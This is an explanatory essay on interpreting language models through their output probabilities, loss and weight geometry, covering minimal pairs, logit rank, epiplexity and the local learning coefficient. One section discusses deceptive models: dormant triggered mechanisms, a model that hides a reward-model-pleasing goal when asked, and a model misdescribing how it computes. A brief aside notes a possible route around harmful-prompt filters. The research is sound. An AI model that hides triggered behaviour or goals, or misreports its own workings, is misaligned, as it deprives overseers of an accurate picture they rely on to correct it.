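# Interpreting AI models from their loss and outputs instead of their internal parts

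## What it means to interpret a model without looking at its parts

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Interpretability is the study of why a model produces the outputs it does. Most researchers in the field trace what the network's internal parts do. A smaller group works without studying individual parts. They analyze the probabilities a model gives, or they make small changes to its weights or alter its training data and measure how much better or worse it then predicts text.

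Studying a model's internal parts is laborious. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words, and their method captured only a fraction of the computation. Methods that rely on loss and outputs assume little about how a network is built, so they might also outlast today's designs. However, a mechanism could fail to affect the quantities these methods measure, either by accident or because it conceals itself.

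### The model as a function

A language model is a function that takes a text x and a long list of numbers w, called the weights, which training adjusts. It outputs a probability p(t | x, w) for each candidate token t. The network's architecture is the kinds of layers it has and how they connect, not the values of its weights. Two networks with quite different architectures can still be compared as functions, because both turn text into probabilities.

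Given the prompt "36+59=", a model might assign a probability of 0.8 to the token "95" and spread the other 0.2 over wrong answers. The log-probability of "95" is then ln 0.8, about −0.22. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and a logarithm turns the product into a sum.

The loss is the number that training reduces. For a language model, it is the average negative log-probability of the actual next token. If the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the right answer to one arithmetic problem and 0.1 to the right answer to another, its loss over the two is (0.22 + 2.30) / 2, or 1.26.

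Code length is nearly the same quantity as log loss. It is minus the log-probability, usually in base 2, so a token with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. The name comes from arithmetic coding, a compression scheme that uses fewer bits for likelier text. Reducing a model's log loss and shortening the compressed text are therefore the same task, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains and *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) also derives. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) evaluates models by their code length divided by the size of the original text, which makes models that split text into different tokens comparable. This measure doesn't include the space needed to store the model.

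KL divergence measures how far a probability distribution P is from another distribution Q. It is the sum over tokens of P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)), which is the average extra code length per token when text from P is compressed with a code built for Q. If P splits evenly between two tokens and Q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the extra length is 0.74 bits per token. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses KL divergence to measure how much a model's predictions change when someone changes its weights.

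The last two terms describe how the loss changes as the weights vary. The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each weight. For a toy loss of (u + v)², where u and v are the weights, the gradient at u = 1, v = 0 is (2, 2). The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and here all four of its entries equal 2. Raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, and because of this flat direction the Hessian has no inverse. A model is singular when many nearby weight settings give the same outputs, as they do here, and neural networks are generally singular. The local learning coefficient describes such models and is roughly a count of the directions in which the data determine the weights.

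### Two programs that add

Now take two programs that add whole numbers from 0 to 99. One is a lookup table with 10,000 stored answers, one for each ordered pair. The other is an algorithm: it adds the units, carries a 1 if they reach ten, and adds the tens. Suppose each gives probability 0.99 to the right total and spreads the rest in the same way. Over all 10,000 sums their losses are equal, their code lengths are equal, and the KL divergence between them is zero. (The table takes more room to store, but code length in the sense above doesn't charge for that.)

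A lookup table and the addition algorithm behave differently outside the range the table covers. For 168 + 57, the table has no entry, while the algorithm needs only one more column. The philosopher Saul Kripke built a puzzle on this kind of difference. If someone has never added a number of 57 or more, their past sums can't show whether they were computing plus or "quus", which gives the same answer as plus when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies the puzzle to language models. It argues that success on a finite test, even one with unfamiliar inputs, doesn't establish which rule a model has acquired. In the paper's addition experiments, models scored near the maximum on numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but their scores collapsed on longer numbers.

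Wider testing would have caught that and is worth doing, but it can easily miss rare cases. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) points out that there are ten billion ways to add two five-digit numbers. The rarest case, a carry that runs through every digit as in 55555 + 44445, makes up 0.002% of them. A random test of 10,000 sums would miss that case about four times in five.

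If the table is made big enough to cover every input the program will ever meet, no test of its answers can distinguish it from the algorithm. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example using two small noisy networks. One was recurrent, with units feeding back into each other, and the other was a simple chain. At a fixed delay, both had the same output probabilities for every input, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay could tell them apart. Recording a single interior unit distinguished them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

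The full table has no internal variables to intervene on. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) illustrates this with a toy system that has two internal variables. A table can reproduce the system's outputs, but nothing in the table corresponds to setting one of the variables to 1. For the adders, the variable is the carry. Forcing the algorithm's carry to 1 makes it compute 22 + 33 as 65, but this intervention can't be made on the table because it has no carry.

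Trained networks also differ in this way, though less starkly. He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a string of bits has so far contained an odd or even number of 1s. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. This difference in the number of units is smaller than the difference between a table and an algorithm. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives a closer match. It describes networks that learned a regression task by first approaching a solution that generalises and then settling on one that memorises.

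Both candidate explanations may also be wrong. When Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it found that one path estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. The model used neither a memorised table nor the longhand method.

### What the investigator has to hold

People usually sort access to a model into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but the meaning of grey-box varies. In *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), it means seeing the probability of an output as well as the output. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it for access to log-probabilities and also to activations inside the network. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it covers logs, system prompts and records of tool calls, but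 not the weights. It is therefore clearer to state what the investigator can access.

The least demanding methods need only a model's outputs, which may be samples, token probabilities or logits (the scores behind the probabilities). With token probabilities, an investigator can compute loss and code length on a probe set (the inputs used for measurement) without access to the weights. But Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators are often allowed only to query a model and read its responses, so they may not get token probabilities. Developers have a reason to withhold log-probabilities, since outsiders can use them to work out details such as a network's internal dimensions.

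An investigator who has the weights can also study the loss as a function of them, keeping the text fixed and measuring how the loss changes as the weights move. Loss-geometry methods do this by perturbing the weights or taking gradients, and they need no account of what the layers do. The two adders show why this might reveal more than outputs do. Their outputs are identical until the programs are damaged. Corrupting one entry in the table makes one sum wrong, while corrupting the carry rule affects every sum whose units reach ten, which is 4,500 of the 10,000. A researcher who saw those 4,500 losses rise together would still have to work out that the sums all involve carrying. Ji and colleagues concede that in real networks, too, geometry cannot by itself identify the computation behind a change.

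Answering some questions requires the loss across training runs or checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the developer saved partway through training. Ji and colleagues could follow Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, through 154 checkpoints because its developers had released them. Retraining is more demanding because it requires the training data and the machinery to run the training again. Measuring the effect of single examples by training on random subsets of the data can take thousands of runs, according to *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021).

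| Method | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Compression score | Token probabilities on a probe set |
| Local learning coefficient | Weights, gradients and a sample of data |
| Influence function | Weights, gradients and the training examples in question |
| Comparison of checkpoints | Saved checkpoints, or at least their outputs |
| Retraining on altered data | Training data, training code and computing power |
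| Removal of an attention head | Weights, and knowledge of which of them form the head |

Many readers won't expect the position of influence functions in that table. An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Computing this estimate requires gradients and Hessian-vector products, which in turn require access to the weights. The technique is often mistakenly classed as black-box because its definition doesn't refer to layers. The title of *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) has probably added to the confusion, since "black-box" there describes networks whose predictions seem hard to explain.

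A measure defined without reference to layers can still depend on them when it is calculated. EK-FAC, a leading approximation for large networks, handles only linear and two-dimensional convolutional layers, so it leaves out influence that runs through attention or normalisation layers. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative that applies to any differentiable model. It avoids the Hessian but still uses gradients to sample weight settings near the trained ones.

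### Finding a part and removing it

Mechanistic interpretability explains a network by identifying the internal components and variables that carry out a computation. A component is a chosen subset of the weights. A typical one is an attention head, which lets a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, use information from earlier positions in the text. Induction heads are attention heads that help continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" has just appeared again, an induction head attends to the "B".

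*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) looked for induction heads by giving models 1,000 common tokens followed by the same 1,000 again. It scored each head by its average attention from a token in the second copy to the token that followed the same token in the first. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested whether such heads matter by setting their attention weights to zero and running the model on a pattern-recognition task. Removing one head made little difference, but removing three or more cut recall by about 76%, so testing only one would have wrongly suggested that these heads don't matter.

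This kind of work explains what individual parts of a model do, which a loss or a code length does not. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) did this for addition, sorting the important attention heads of the model GPT-J by whether they pass along the two numbers or their sum. But the search requires attention heads, so the induction score can't be applied to a network without attention. Loss-geometry methods also sometimes perturb one head at a time, which requires knowing which weights belong to the head but not what the head does.

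### Deception, dormant and active

Deception here means any behaviour that gives overseers a false picture, even without intent. For example, when Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, which did not match what they had found inside the model. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations and learned to do arithmetic separately.

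Interpretation is harder when a mechanism stays hidden while the model's answers look right. A dormant mechanism is inactive until the input contains a trigger, a feature that switches on a behaviour the model otherwise does not show. For example, an adder might have an extra rule that makes the total 100 too low whenever the first number is 7,777. Unless the probe set includes a sum with 7,777 as its first number, the rule never runs, and the program's loss is exactly that of an ordinary adder.

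An active mechanism runs during ordinary use and produces good behaviour for a concealed reason. For example, an adder might predict the total its checker expects and return that, which would be right as long as the checker is competent. The weights behind this prediction affect the loss on every tested sum, while those behind the 7,777 rule affect it on none, so a method that perturbs weights would find an effect only in the first case. Anthropic describes a model nearer to the active kind, a variant of Claude that researchers had trained to cater to the biases of reward models, which score outputs during training. The variant tended not to reveal this goal when asked directly, but the researchers found traces of it by looking inside the model.

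Suppose two models agree on every input anyone has tested. Can we tell which computation produced each model's answers from its token probabilities, or from how its loss changes when the weights or training data change? Can we still tell if the architecture is unfamiliar or the computation hides itself?

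## What a model's output probabilities reveal in theory

An investigator who has only a model's token probabilities can test whether its outputs follow a rule, such as a rule of grammar, and look for patterns that hold across thousands of prompts. If they also have a record of the training run, they can estimate how much structure the model learned from its data.

### Sentences that differ in one feature

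A minimal pair is two sentences that are the same except for one feature, which makes one of them break a rule. "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" form a pair that tests whether verbs agree with their subjects. The log-probabilities of a sentence's tokens add up to that of the whole sentence, and a model might give these (invented) values:

| Part of the sentence | With "are" | With "is" |
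|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | −14.0 | −14.0 |
| are / is | −1.2 | −4.3 |
| on the table | −4.9 | −5.1 |
| Whole sentence | −20.1 | −23.4 |

The opening words cancel because both sentences share them. The totals differ by 3.3, so the model gives the grammatical sentence about 27 times (e^3.3) the probability of the other. "Cabinet" is singular and comes right before the verb, so a model that matched verbs to the nearest noun would have given "is" the higher probability.

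One pair is weak evidence, so researchers test many pairs and count how often the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen introduced this as a systematic test of language models in 2018. BLiMP, a later collection, has 67,000 English pairs in 67 sets, according to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026).

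The comparison is necessary because a sentence's probability depends on its topic as well as its grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, suppose that a writer picks a message m and usually expresses it grammatically, but makes an error with some small probability ε. For a minimal pair they derive, approximately:

log P(grammatical) ≈ log P(m)

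log P(ungrammatical) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

The constant A accounts for the number of possible errors and for other messages that a single error could turn into the same sentence. Subtracting one line from the other cancels log P(m), so the difference depends on the error and not on the topic. In the invented pair, ε times A would be about 1/27.

When two sentences aren't a matched pair, their topics can affect their probabilities more than their grammar does. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. Some linguists, including Evelina Leivada, argue that if probability reflected grammar at all, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues tested this by pooling sentences from five English datasets and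 scoring them with GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B. A random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. Hu and colleagues' theory predicts this overlap, so the lack of a threshold isn't evidence against using minimal pairs. On standard minimal pairs, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. Some of the failures may come from pairs whose messages don't quite match.

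*BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian collection of pairs, points out that summed log-probability penalises longer sentences, so a difference in length within a pair can also distort the result. One correction, the syntactic log-odds ratio, subtracts the log-probability based on word frequencies alone, then divides by the sentence's length. When researchers compare answers to a question, the probability of the right answer may split between "Paris" and "PARIS", and a wrong answer with only one spelling can then get a higher probability than either.

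### What a passed test leaves open

A model whose outputs follow the rule on the tested sentences might only be remembering common sequences of words. In *BLiMPPI*, Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) measured how far such memory can go. They built 12,866 sentence pairs in 33 languages around words like "anymore", which normally need a negation or something similar. "She does not drink milk anymore" is fine, but "She drinks milk anymore" is not. A 5-gram model, which only counts sequences of up to five words, chose the right sentence 63.2% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

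Twelve multilingual language models averaged 94.5% on the pairs that the 5-gram model solved and 87.7% on the rest. On the solved pairs, a model could answer correctly by knowing a rule or by remembering phrases. The 87.7% is better evidence that the models know rules, since counts of short sequences don't explain it, but something other than rules still might. The gap between the two groups was 13.1 percentage points for Google's Gemma 3 with a billion weights and 2.8 for the version with 27 billion, so larger models seem to depend less on whatever the 5-gram model picks up.

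Even a model that follows a rule may apply it with one mechanism or several. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, investigated this with activation patching. They ran a model on one sentence, replaced a single component's output with its output on a slightly different sentence, and measured how the prediction changed. In Pythia-1B, seven constructions that link a word like "who" to a gap later in the sentence relied on the same few attention heads. Eight constructions that allow "any" or "ever" had no such shared mechanism. A model could score high on minimal pairs in either case. When the researchers amplified three of the shared heads, BLiMP scores on gap constructions rose or stayed level, which supports their account, but they had to look inside the model to find those heads.

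The same thing happens with tasks other than grammar. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of task variants. The circuit that explained a model's behaviour on one variant often didn't explain its behaviour on another variant of the same task. For some pairs, neither variant's circuit explained the other variant, although this didn't happen with the arithmetic variants.

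### The logit matrix

A minimal pair tests one rule that somebody thought of in advance. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, look for structure without choosing a rule. They build a matrix whose rows are histories, meaning texts the model has already received. Each column combines a future f, which is some further text, with a candidate next token z. The entry for history h is the mean-centred logit

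L(z | h, f) = log p(z | h followed by f) − the average of log p over all possible next tokens.

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums can produce all the others. A model has logit rank d if no matrix of this kind has a rank above d, whichever histories and futures it covers. If the rank is low, the model's logits after any history are a weighted sum of its logits after the same few histories.

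A toy model makes this concrete. It has two tokens, A and B, and c is the number of As so far minus the number of Bs. The logit for A is c and the logit for B is −c, so the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^(−2c)). This table gives the logit for A:

| History | No future | Future "A" | Future "B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| AB | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| BB | −2 | −1 | −3 |

The rank is 2 because the top row isn't a multiple of the middle row, and the bottom row is twice the middle row minus the top row. In the first column, for example, 2 × 0 − 2 = −2. The columns for token B hold the same numbers with the signs reversed, so they don't raise the rank. Adding more histories or futures doesn't raise it either, because every entry is the count for the history plus the count for the future.

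The relationship between the rows also predicts new columns, so we can work out the model's output on a text by running it only on other texts. For example, after the future "AAA", the logit for A is 5 if the history was AA and 3 if it was AB. For BB it must therefore be 2 × 3 − 5 = 1, which gives A a probability of 0.88. Counting confirms the logit, since BBAAA has three As and two Bs.

A real language model doesn't have to behave this way. In nearly all current models, the last step turns a vector of limited size into logits, which limits the rank of the matrix of next-token logits when there is no future text. This limit doesn't extend to matrices with longer futures. In the toy model, the two next-token logits are always c times (1, −1), so the matrix without future text has rank 1. It would still have rank 1 if c were an arbitrary number for each text instead of a count, but a matrix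 with every ten-token history as a row and every ten-token future as a column could then have rank 1,024.

### How close real models come to low rank

Golowich and colleagues tested OLMo models with one and seven billion weights, Llama and Gemma models with about one billion, and Mamba-1.4b, a state-space model rather than a transformer. They used up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, mostly fragments of Wikipedia, and kept the 50 most likely next tokens for each future. They also ran tests on scientific papers, code, mathematics and web text.

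These matrices need not have exactly low rank, so the researchers measured how well a low-rank matrix approximates each one. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns of decreasing size, and the sizes are its singular values. In the trained models, the size of the i-th pattern fell roughly as 1/i^α, with α slightly above 1/2 in most cases and 0.536 for OLMo-7b. An untrained OLMo-1b had an α of about 0.374. When α is above 1/2, the number of patterns needed for a given accuracy stays fixed as the matrix grows, but when α is below 1/2, that number grows in proportion to the matrix.

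This is good evidence that training produces the structure, but 0.536 is only just above the threshold. Golowich and colleagues note that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows, which makes it risky to extrapolate to all possible texts. A fixed number of patterns can also be huge. With α at 0.536, halving the remaining error in an unlimited matrix would take more than 200 million times as many patterns.

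Still, the structure is strong enough to generate text. The researchers took a target prompt and fitted weights so that a weighted sum of the logits from 40,000 other histories approximated the target's logits. To write a continuation, they appended the words generated so far to each of those histories, combined the resulting logits with the same weights, and sampled the next token. They then repeated the experiment after shuffling all the tokens among the histories, which turned them into nonsense. The continuations got worse, but over 15 tokens the combined logits still gave probabilities closer to OLMo-1b's than an earlier checkpoint of the model did. One prompt described a radio station in Stuart, Oklahoma, and some continuations had it broadcasting to Tulsa, also in Oklahoma.

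Fitting the weights still required running the model on the target prompt followed by various nonsense futures, so the target was absent only from the generation step. The researchers suggest that a different model could supply the weights, since relationships between histories overlap considerably across trained models. If so, someone might get around a filter that blocks harmful prompts, though the researchers had not tried either idea.

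### A simple model with the same probabilities

Low logit rank also has an exact theoretical meaning. Golowich and colleagues proved that, for texts of a fixed length, a model's logit matrices have rank at most d exactly when an input-switched affine network with d hidden numbers can reproduce its probabilities. Such a network keeps a vector x as its state. Each new token z multiplies the state by a matrix that belongs to that token (and, in the version they use, to that position in the text), and another matrix B turns the state into logits:

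x_new = A_z x_old, with next-token probabilities softmax(Bx)

Softmax turns logits into probabilities. The toy model's state is the pair (1, c). Token A changes it to (1, c + 1) and token B to (1, c − 1). The state includes the constant 1 because each update is a matrix multiplication, which needs the 1 to add to c or subtract from it.

The equivalence provides a simple machine that imitates the model, but the theorem only concerns probabilities, so it doesn't show that the model itself computes with c as a hidden variable. A lookup table that stored the right logits for every string up to some length would have the same matrix and pair with the same two-number network, even though it never counts anything.

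*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) examines whether an outsider could construct the imitation efficiently. Samples of text are not enough, because even a model of logit rank 2 can encode noisy parity, a problem about whether a hidden selection of bits has an odd sum. Most experts believe that no efficient algorithm can learn noisy parity from samples. The paper therefore lets the outsider submit any text and receive the logits for every possible next token. It proves that if the model is close enough to low rank, an algorithm with this access can learn a good approximation to the model's whole distribution, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text.

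The guarantee applies only if the error of the best rank-d approximation falls at least as fast as 1/d^C for some sufficiently large C. In a test on OLMo2-1b, the error fell at about 1/d^0.1, so halving it takes roughly a thousand times the rank. The theorem doesn't yet cover that model, but a simplified form of the algorithm learned to imitate a small model trained on children's stories. The rank-4,000 imitation produced readable but odd sentences such as "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house."

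### How much a learner takes from its data

The remaining measures describe learning. In prequential coding, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the next piece of text using the current network's probabilities, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train on that piece, which keeps their networks identical. The total code length is the sum of the losses along the way, each measured before the network has trained on the text in question:

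code length = Σ −log₂ P_i(Z_i)

where P_i is the network at step i and Z_i is the text it receives next. At the end the receiver has both the data and a trained network, though nobody sent any weights.

An earlier attempt to measure what a limited learner can use is V-information, or usable information, which Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020. Shannon's information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom an encrypted message contains as much information as the original. V-information restricts the observer to a chosen set V of predictors. The usable information X contains about Y is the lowest average loss these predictors can achieve on Y without seeing X, minus the lowest after seeing it. If the losses are 1 bit and 0.4 bits, X contains 0.6 bits of usable information about Y. An encrypted message contains close to no usable information for predictors that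 can't break the cipher.

V-information needs a particular Y to predict. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, wanted to measure the learnable structure in a dataset without choosing a task. They consider all programs P that assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over possible datasets. This sum is a two-part code, with one part for the model and one for the data given the model. Epiplexity is the first part, the length of the best program. The second part is the time-bounded entropy, which is what still looks random to an observer with that time limit. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator has almost no epiplexity and nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy, even though a short program produced it.

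Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate epiplexity from the loss curve. They take the prequential code length and subtract what the same training data would cost under the final network. The result is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Suppose a network trains on five blocks of 1,000 tokens, with these invented losses in bits per token:

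| Data | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Area above final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 11,000 bits |
| Random tokens | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 bits |
| One token repeated | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 bits |

For the ordinary text, the final loss is 3, so the area is (7 + 3 + 1) × 1,000. A model can learn nothing from random tokens and very little from a repeated token, so both score low.

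Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate isn't rigorous. Each of the two code lengths is only an upper bound, and the difference between two upper bounds needn't be a bound on anything. The argument also doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit. They offer a sounder method in which a student network learns from text that a teacher network generates, and the code length is approximately the sum of the KL divergences between teacher and student. This method is typically 2 to 10 times slower. The loss-curve estimates were usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly ranked datasets in a similar order. The 11,000 bits above would therefore be more useful for comparing datasets than as an absolute amount.

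Their experiments with cellular automata show that epiplexity can be very different from the length of the rule that generated the data. Each automaton is a row of 64 cells that repeatedly update according to their neighbours' states, and networks had to predict the row after 48 updates. All the update rules are equally short. Under rule 15 the networks learned the task quickly, so epiplexity was low. Under rule 30 they made no progress, so epiplexity was also low and the data looked entirely random. Under rule 54 they kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high. An observer with unlimited time would need only the short rule in each case.

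The order of the data matters too. For networks trained on chess games, putting the final board position before the moves instead of after them gave a higher loss but also a higher epiplexity. This is probably because working back from a position to the moves requires a better grasp of the board. The difference disappeared with little computing power.

Epiplexity measures how much a learner with limited computing power extracts from data. It doesn't describe how a particular model works. For example, an estimate of 11,000 bits for a network trained on sums would be the same whether those bits encoded a carrying rule, a partial table of answers or a mixture of the two.

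### Identical probabilities, identical descriptions

If two models assign the same probability to every text, they get the same score on every minimal pair and have the same logit matrix. They also occupy the same point on maps that place models by the log-likelihoods they give to shared texts. Swapping one for the other doesn't change the logit differences between a model and its fine-tuned version. Prequential code lengths are a partial exception because they depend on the training run, so two networks that end with the same probabilities can have different code lengths if their loss curves differed. But if their probabilities match at every step of training, their code lengths match too, even if the networks differ internally.

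No number of trials could distinguish the two small noisy networks described earlier by their outputs, and the same problem arises more generally. He and colleagues proved that every recurrent network of the kind they studied has a counterpart without feedback that gives the same output probabilities for every input at a chosen delay.

Different models with identical output probabilities are a theoretical extreme, but models that merely score the same are much more common. He et al. compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random seeds. The task was to complete sentences like "After Ann and Ben met, Ben gave the book to" with the right name. All six models were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate, but GPT-2 small used three attention heads to carry the answer, while the others each used two. Because the models' probabilities are not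 identical, a detailed enough comparison of outputs could tell them apart, but it still wouldn't reveal how many heads each one uses.

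## What the shape of the loss around trained weights reveals in theory

Models with identical output probabilities can still respond differently to small changes in their weights. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes how the loss behaves around a particular setting of the weights. It covers singular models, in which many nearby settings give the same outputs.

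### Why neural networks are singular

Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models. In a regular model, different weights give different probabilities, and moving the weights slightly in any direction changes the probabilities at a nonzero rate. A straight line with an adjustable slope and intercept is regular, because no two choices of slope and intercept give the same line.

Neural networks break both conditions. Suppose a hidden unit multiplies its input by a weight a, replaces any negative result with zero, and multiplies the result by a second weight b. It computes the same function with a = 1 and b = 6 as with a = 2 and b = 3. If b is 0, the unit has no effect on the output and a can take any value. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, also leaves the output unchanged.

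Some settings of a network's weights can be changed in more ways than others without changing its outputs. There are many more such ways if half of the network's units have no effect than if every unit matters. The shape of the loss around the trained weights might therefore carry information about how the network does its task that a count of its weights can't provide.

### How quickly the low-loss region shrinks

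The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this freedom by volume. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from weights w* at a local minimum of the loss. They let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is less than ε above that minimum. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC. The multiplicity m is a whole number, equal to 1 in regular models, and c is a constant.

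Four toy losses show what the exponent measures. Each has two weights, u and v, that range from −1 to 1, and a minimum of zero at u = v = 0.

| Loss | Settings within ε of the minimum | LLC | Area at ε = 0.01 | Area at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | A disc | 1 | 0.031 | 0.00031 |
| (u + v)² | A diagonal strip | 1/2 | 0.39 | 0.040 |
| u²v² | A cross along both axes | 1/2 | 1.32 | 0.22 |
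| u⁴ | An upright strip | 1/4 | 1.26 | 0.40 |

The disc has radius √ε and area πε, so when ε falls by a factor of 100, the area does too. The diagonal strip has an area of about 4√ε, which falls by a factor of ten. For u²v² the area is 2√ε(2 + ln 1/ε). The exponent is again 1/2, but the multiplicity is 2, and because of the logarithm the area falls by a factor of only about six. The last strip has area 4ε^(1/4), which falls by a factor of only about three.

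When the loss is a product of even powers of separate weights, such as u^(2j)v^(2k), the LLC is the smaller of 1/(2j) and 1/(2k), and the multiplicity is 2 if they tie. Other losses need a change of variables first. Writing s for u + v turns the second loss into s², which gives an LLC of 1/2. For u² + v², the substitution v = ut gives u²(1 + t²), but it also multiplies areas by |u|, which raises the LLC from 1/2 to 1. A theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 guarantees that suitable substitutions exist for every smooth loss of the kind the theory covers.

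In a regular model with d weights, the LLC is d/2, so each weight contributes 1/2. A direction in which the loss rises more slowly than quadratically contributes less, and a completely flat direction contributes nothing. The Hessian can't capture all of these differences. For example, all the second derivatives of u²v² and u⁴ are zero at the origin, but the LLC is 1/2 for u²v² and 1/4 for u⁴.

The LLC, λ, is also about the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights precisely enough to halve a small error ε. Unlike measures of flatness based on the Hessian, the LLC stays the same under smooth, reversible changes of coordinates, such as doubling a and halving b in the unit above (as long as neither is zero). Such changes stretch volumes by a bounded factor, which alters c but not the exponent λ.

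### Which solutions the theory favours

The LLC matters in Bayesian learning, where a probability distribution over all weight settings takes the place of a single trained network. After n examples, this posterior distribution is proportional to a starting distribution times exp(−nL_n(w)), where L_n is the average loss on the examples. Adding up the unnormalised posterior over a small region around w* and taking minus the logarithm gives the region's free energy:

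F ≈ n·L_n(w*) + λ ln n

A region with lower free energy holds more of the posterior probability. Its first term penalises a poor fit, and its second penalises solutions with a small low-loss region.

In an invented example, solution A has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 50. With 10,000 examples, the free energy is about 5,092 for A and 5,361 for B, so the posterior favours A even though A fits the data worse. With 100,000 examples, it is about 50,115 for A and 49,576 for B, so the posterior favours B. The switch comes at around 43,000 examples. If the losses are equal, the posterior favours the solution with the lower LLC whenever the number of examples, n, is large. An LLC lower by 2 multiplies a solution's odds by n², or a million for 1,000 examples, apart from smaller terms that the formula leaves out.

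Watanabe proved this for Bayesian learning. Ordinary training instead follows gradients to a single setting of the weights. Nobody has proved that the same preference applies there, although Lau and colleagues suspect it does.

A low LLC also doesn't have to mean a simple algorithm. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight w between 0 and 1:

f(x) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

Here f₁ returns its input and f₂ is a random lookup table. If f₁ is the right answer, the minimum is at w = 1 and the LLC is 1/2. If the table is the right answer, the minimum is at w = 0, where the output depends on w only through w⁸, so the squared error grows as w¹⁶ and the LLC is 1/16. The posterior would therefore favour the table over a simple rule that fits equally well. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived, since a real network's weights do more than blend two ready-made functions. Still,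 it shows that the LLC measures how hard a solution is for a particular model to express, which depends on the model's design as well as on the task.

### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead sample weight settings near the trained ones and record how much worse they predict. The samples come from a localized posterior:

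p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ·L_n(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²)

The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the distribution favours low loss, and the localization strength γ controls how strongly it favours weights close to w*. According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), γ should be small enough for the samples to cover the whole basin around the minimum, but large enough to keep them out of neighbouring basins.

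To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent. It starts at w* and repeats one update:

w_new = w + (η/2)·[−nβ·∇L_batch(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise

The first term in the brackets moves the weights towards lower loss, using the gradient on a small batch of data. The second pulls them back towards w*. The noise has variance η, which is also the step size, and keeps the weights from settling. Each update takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

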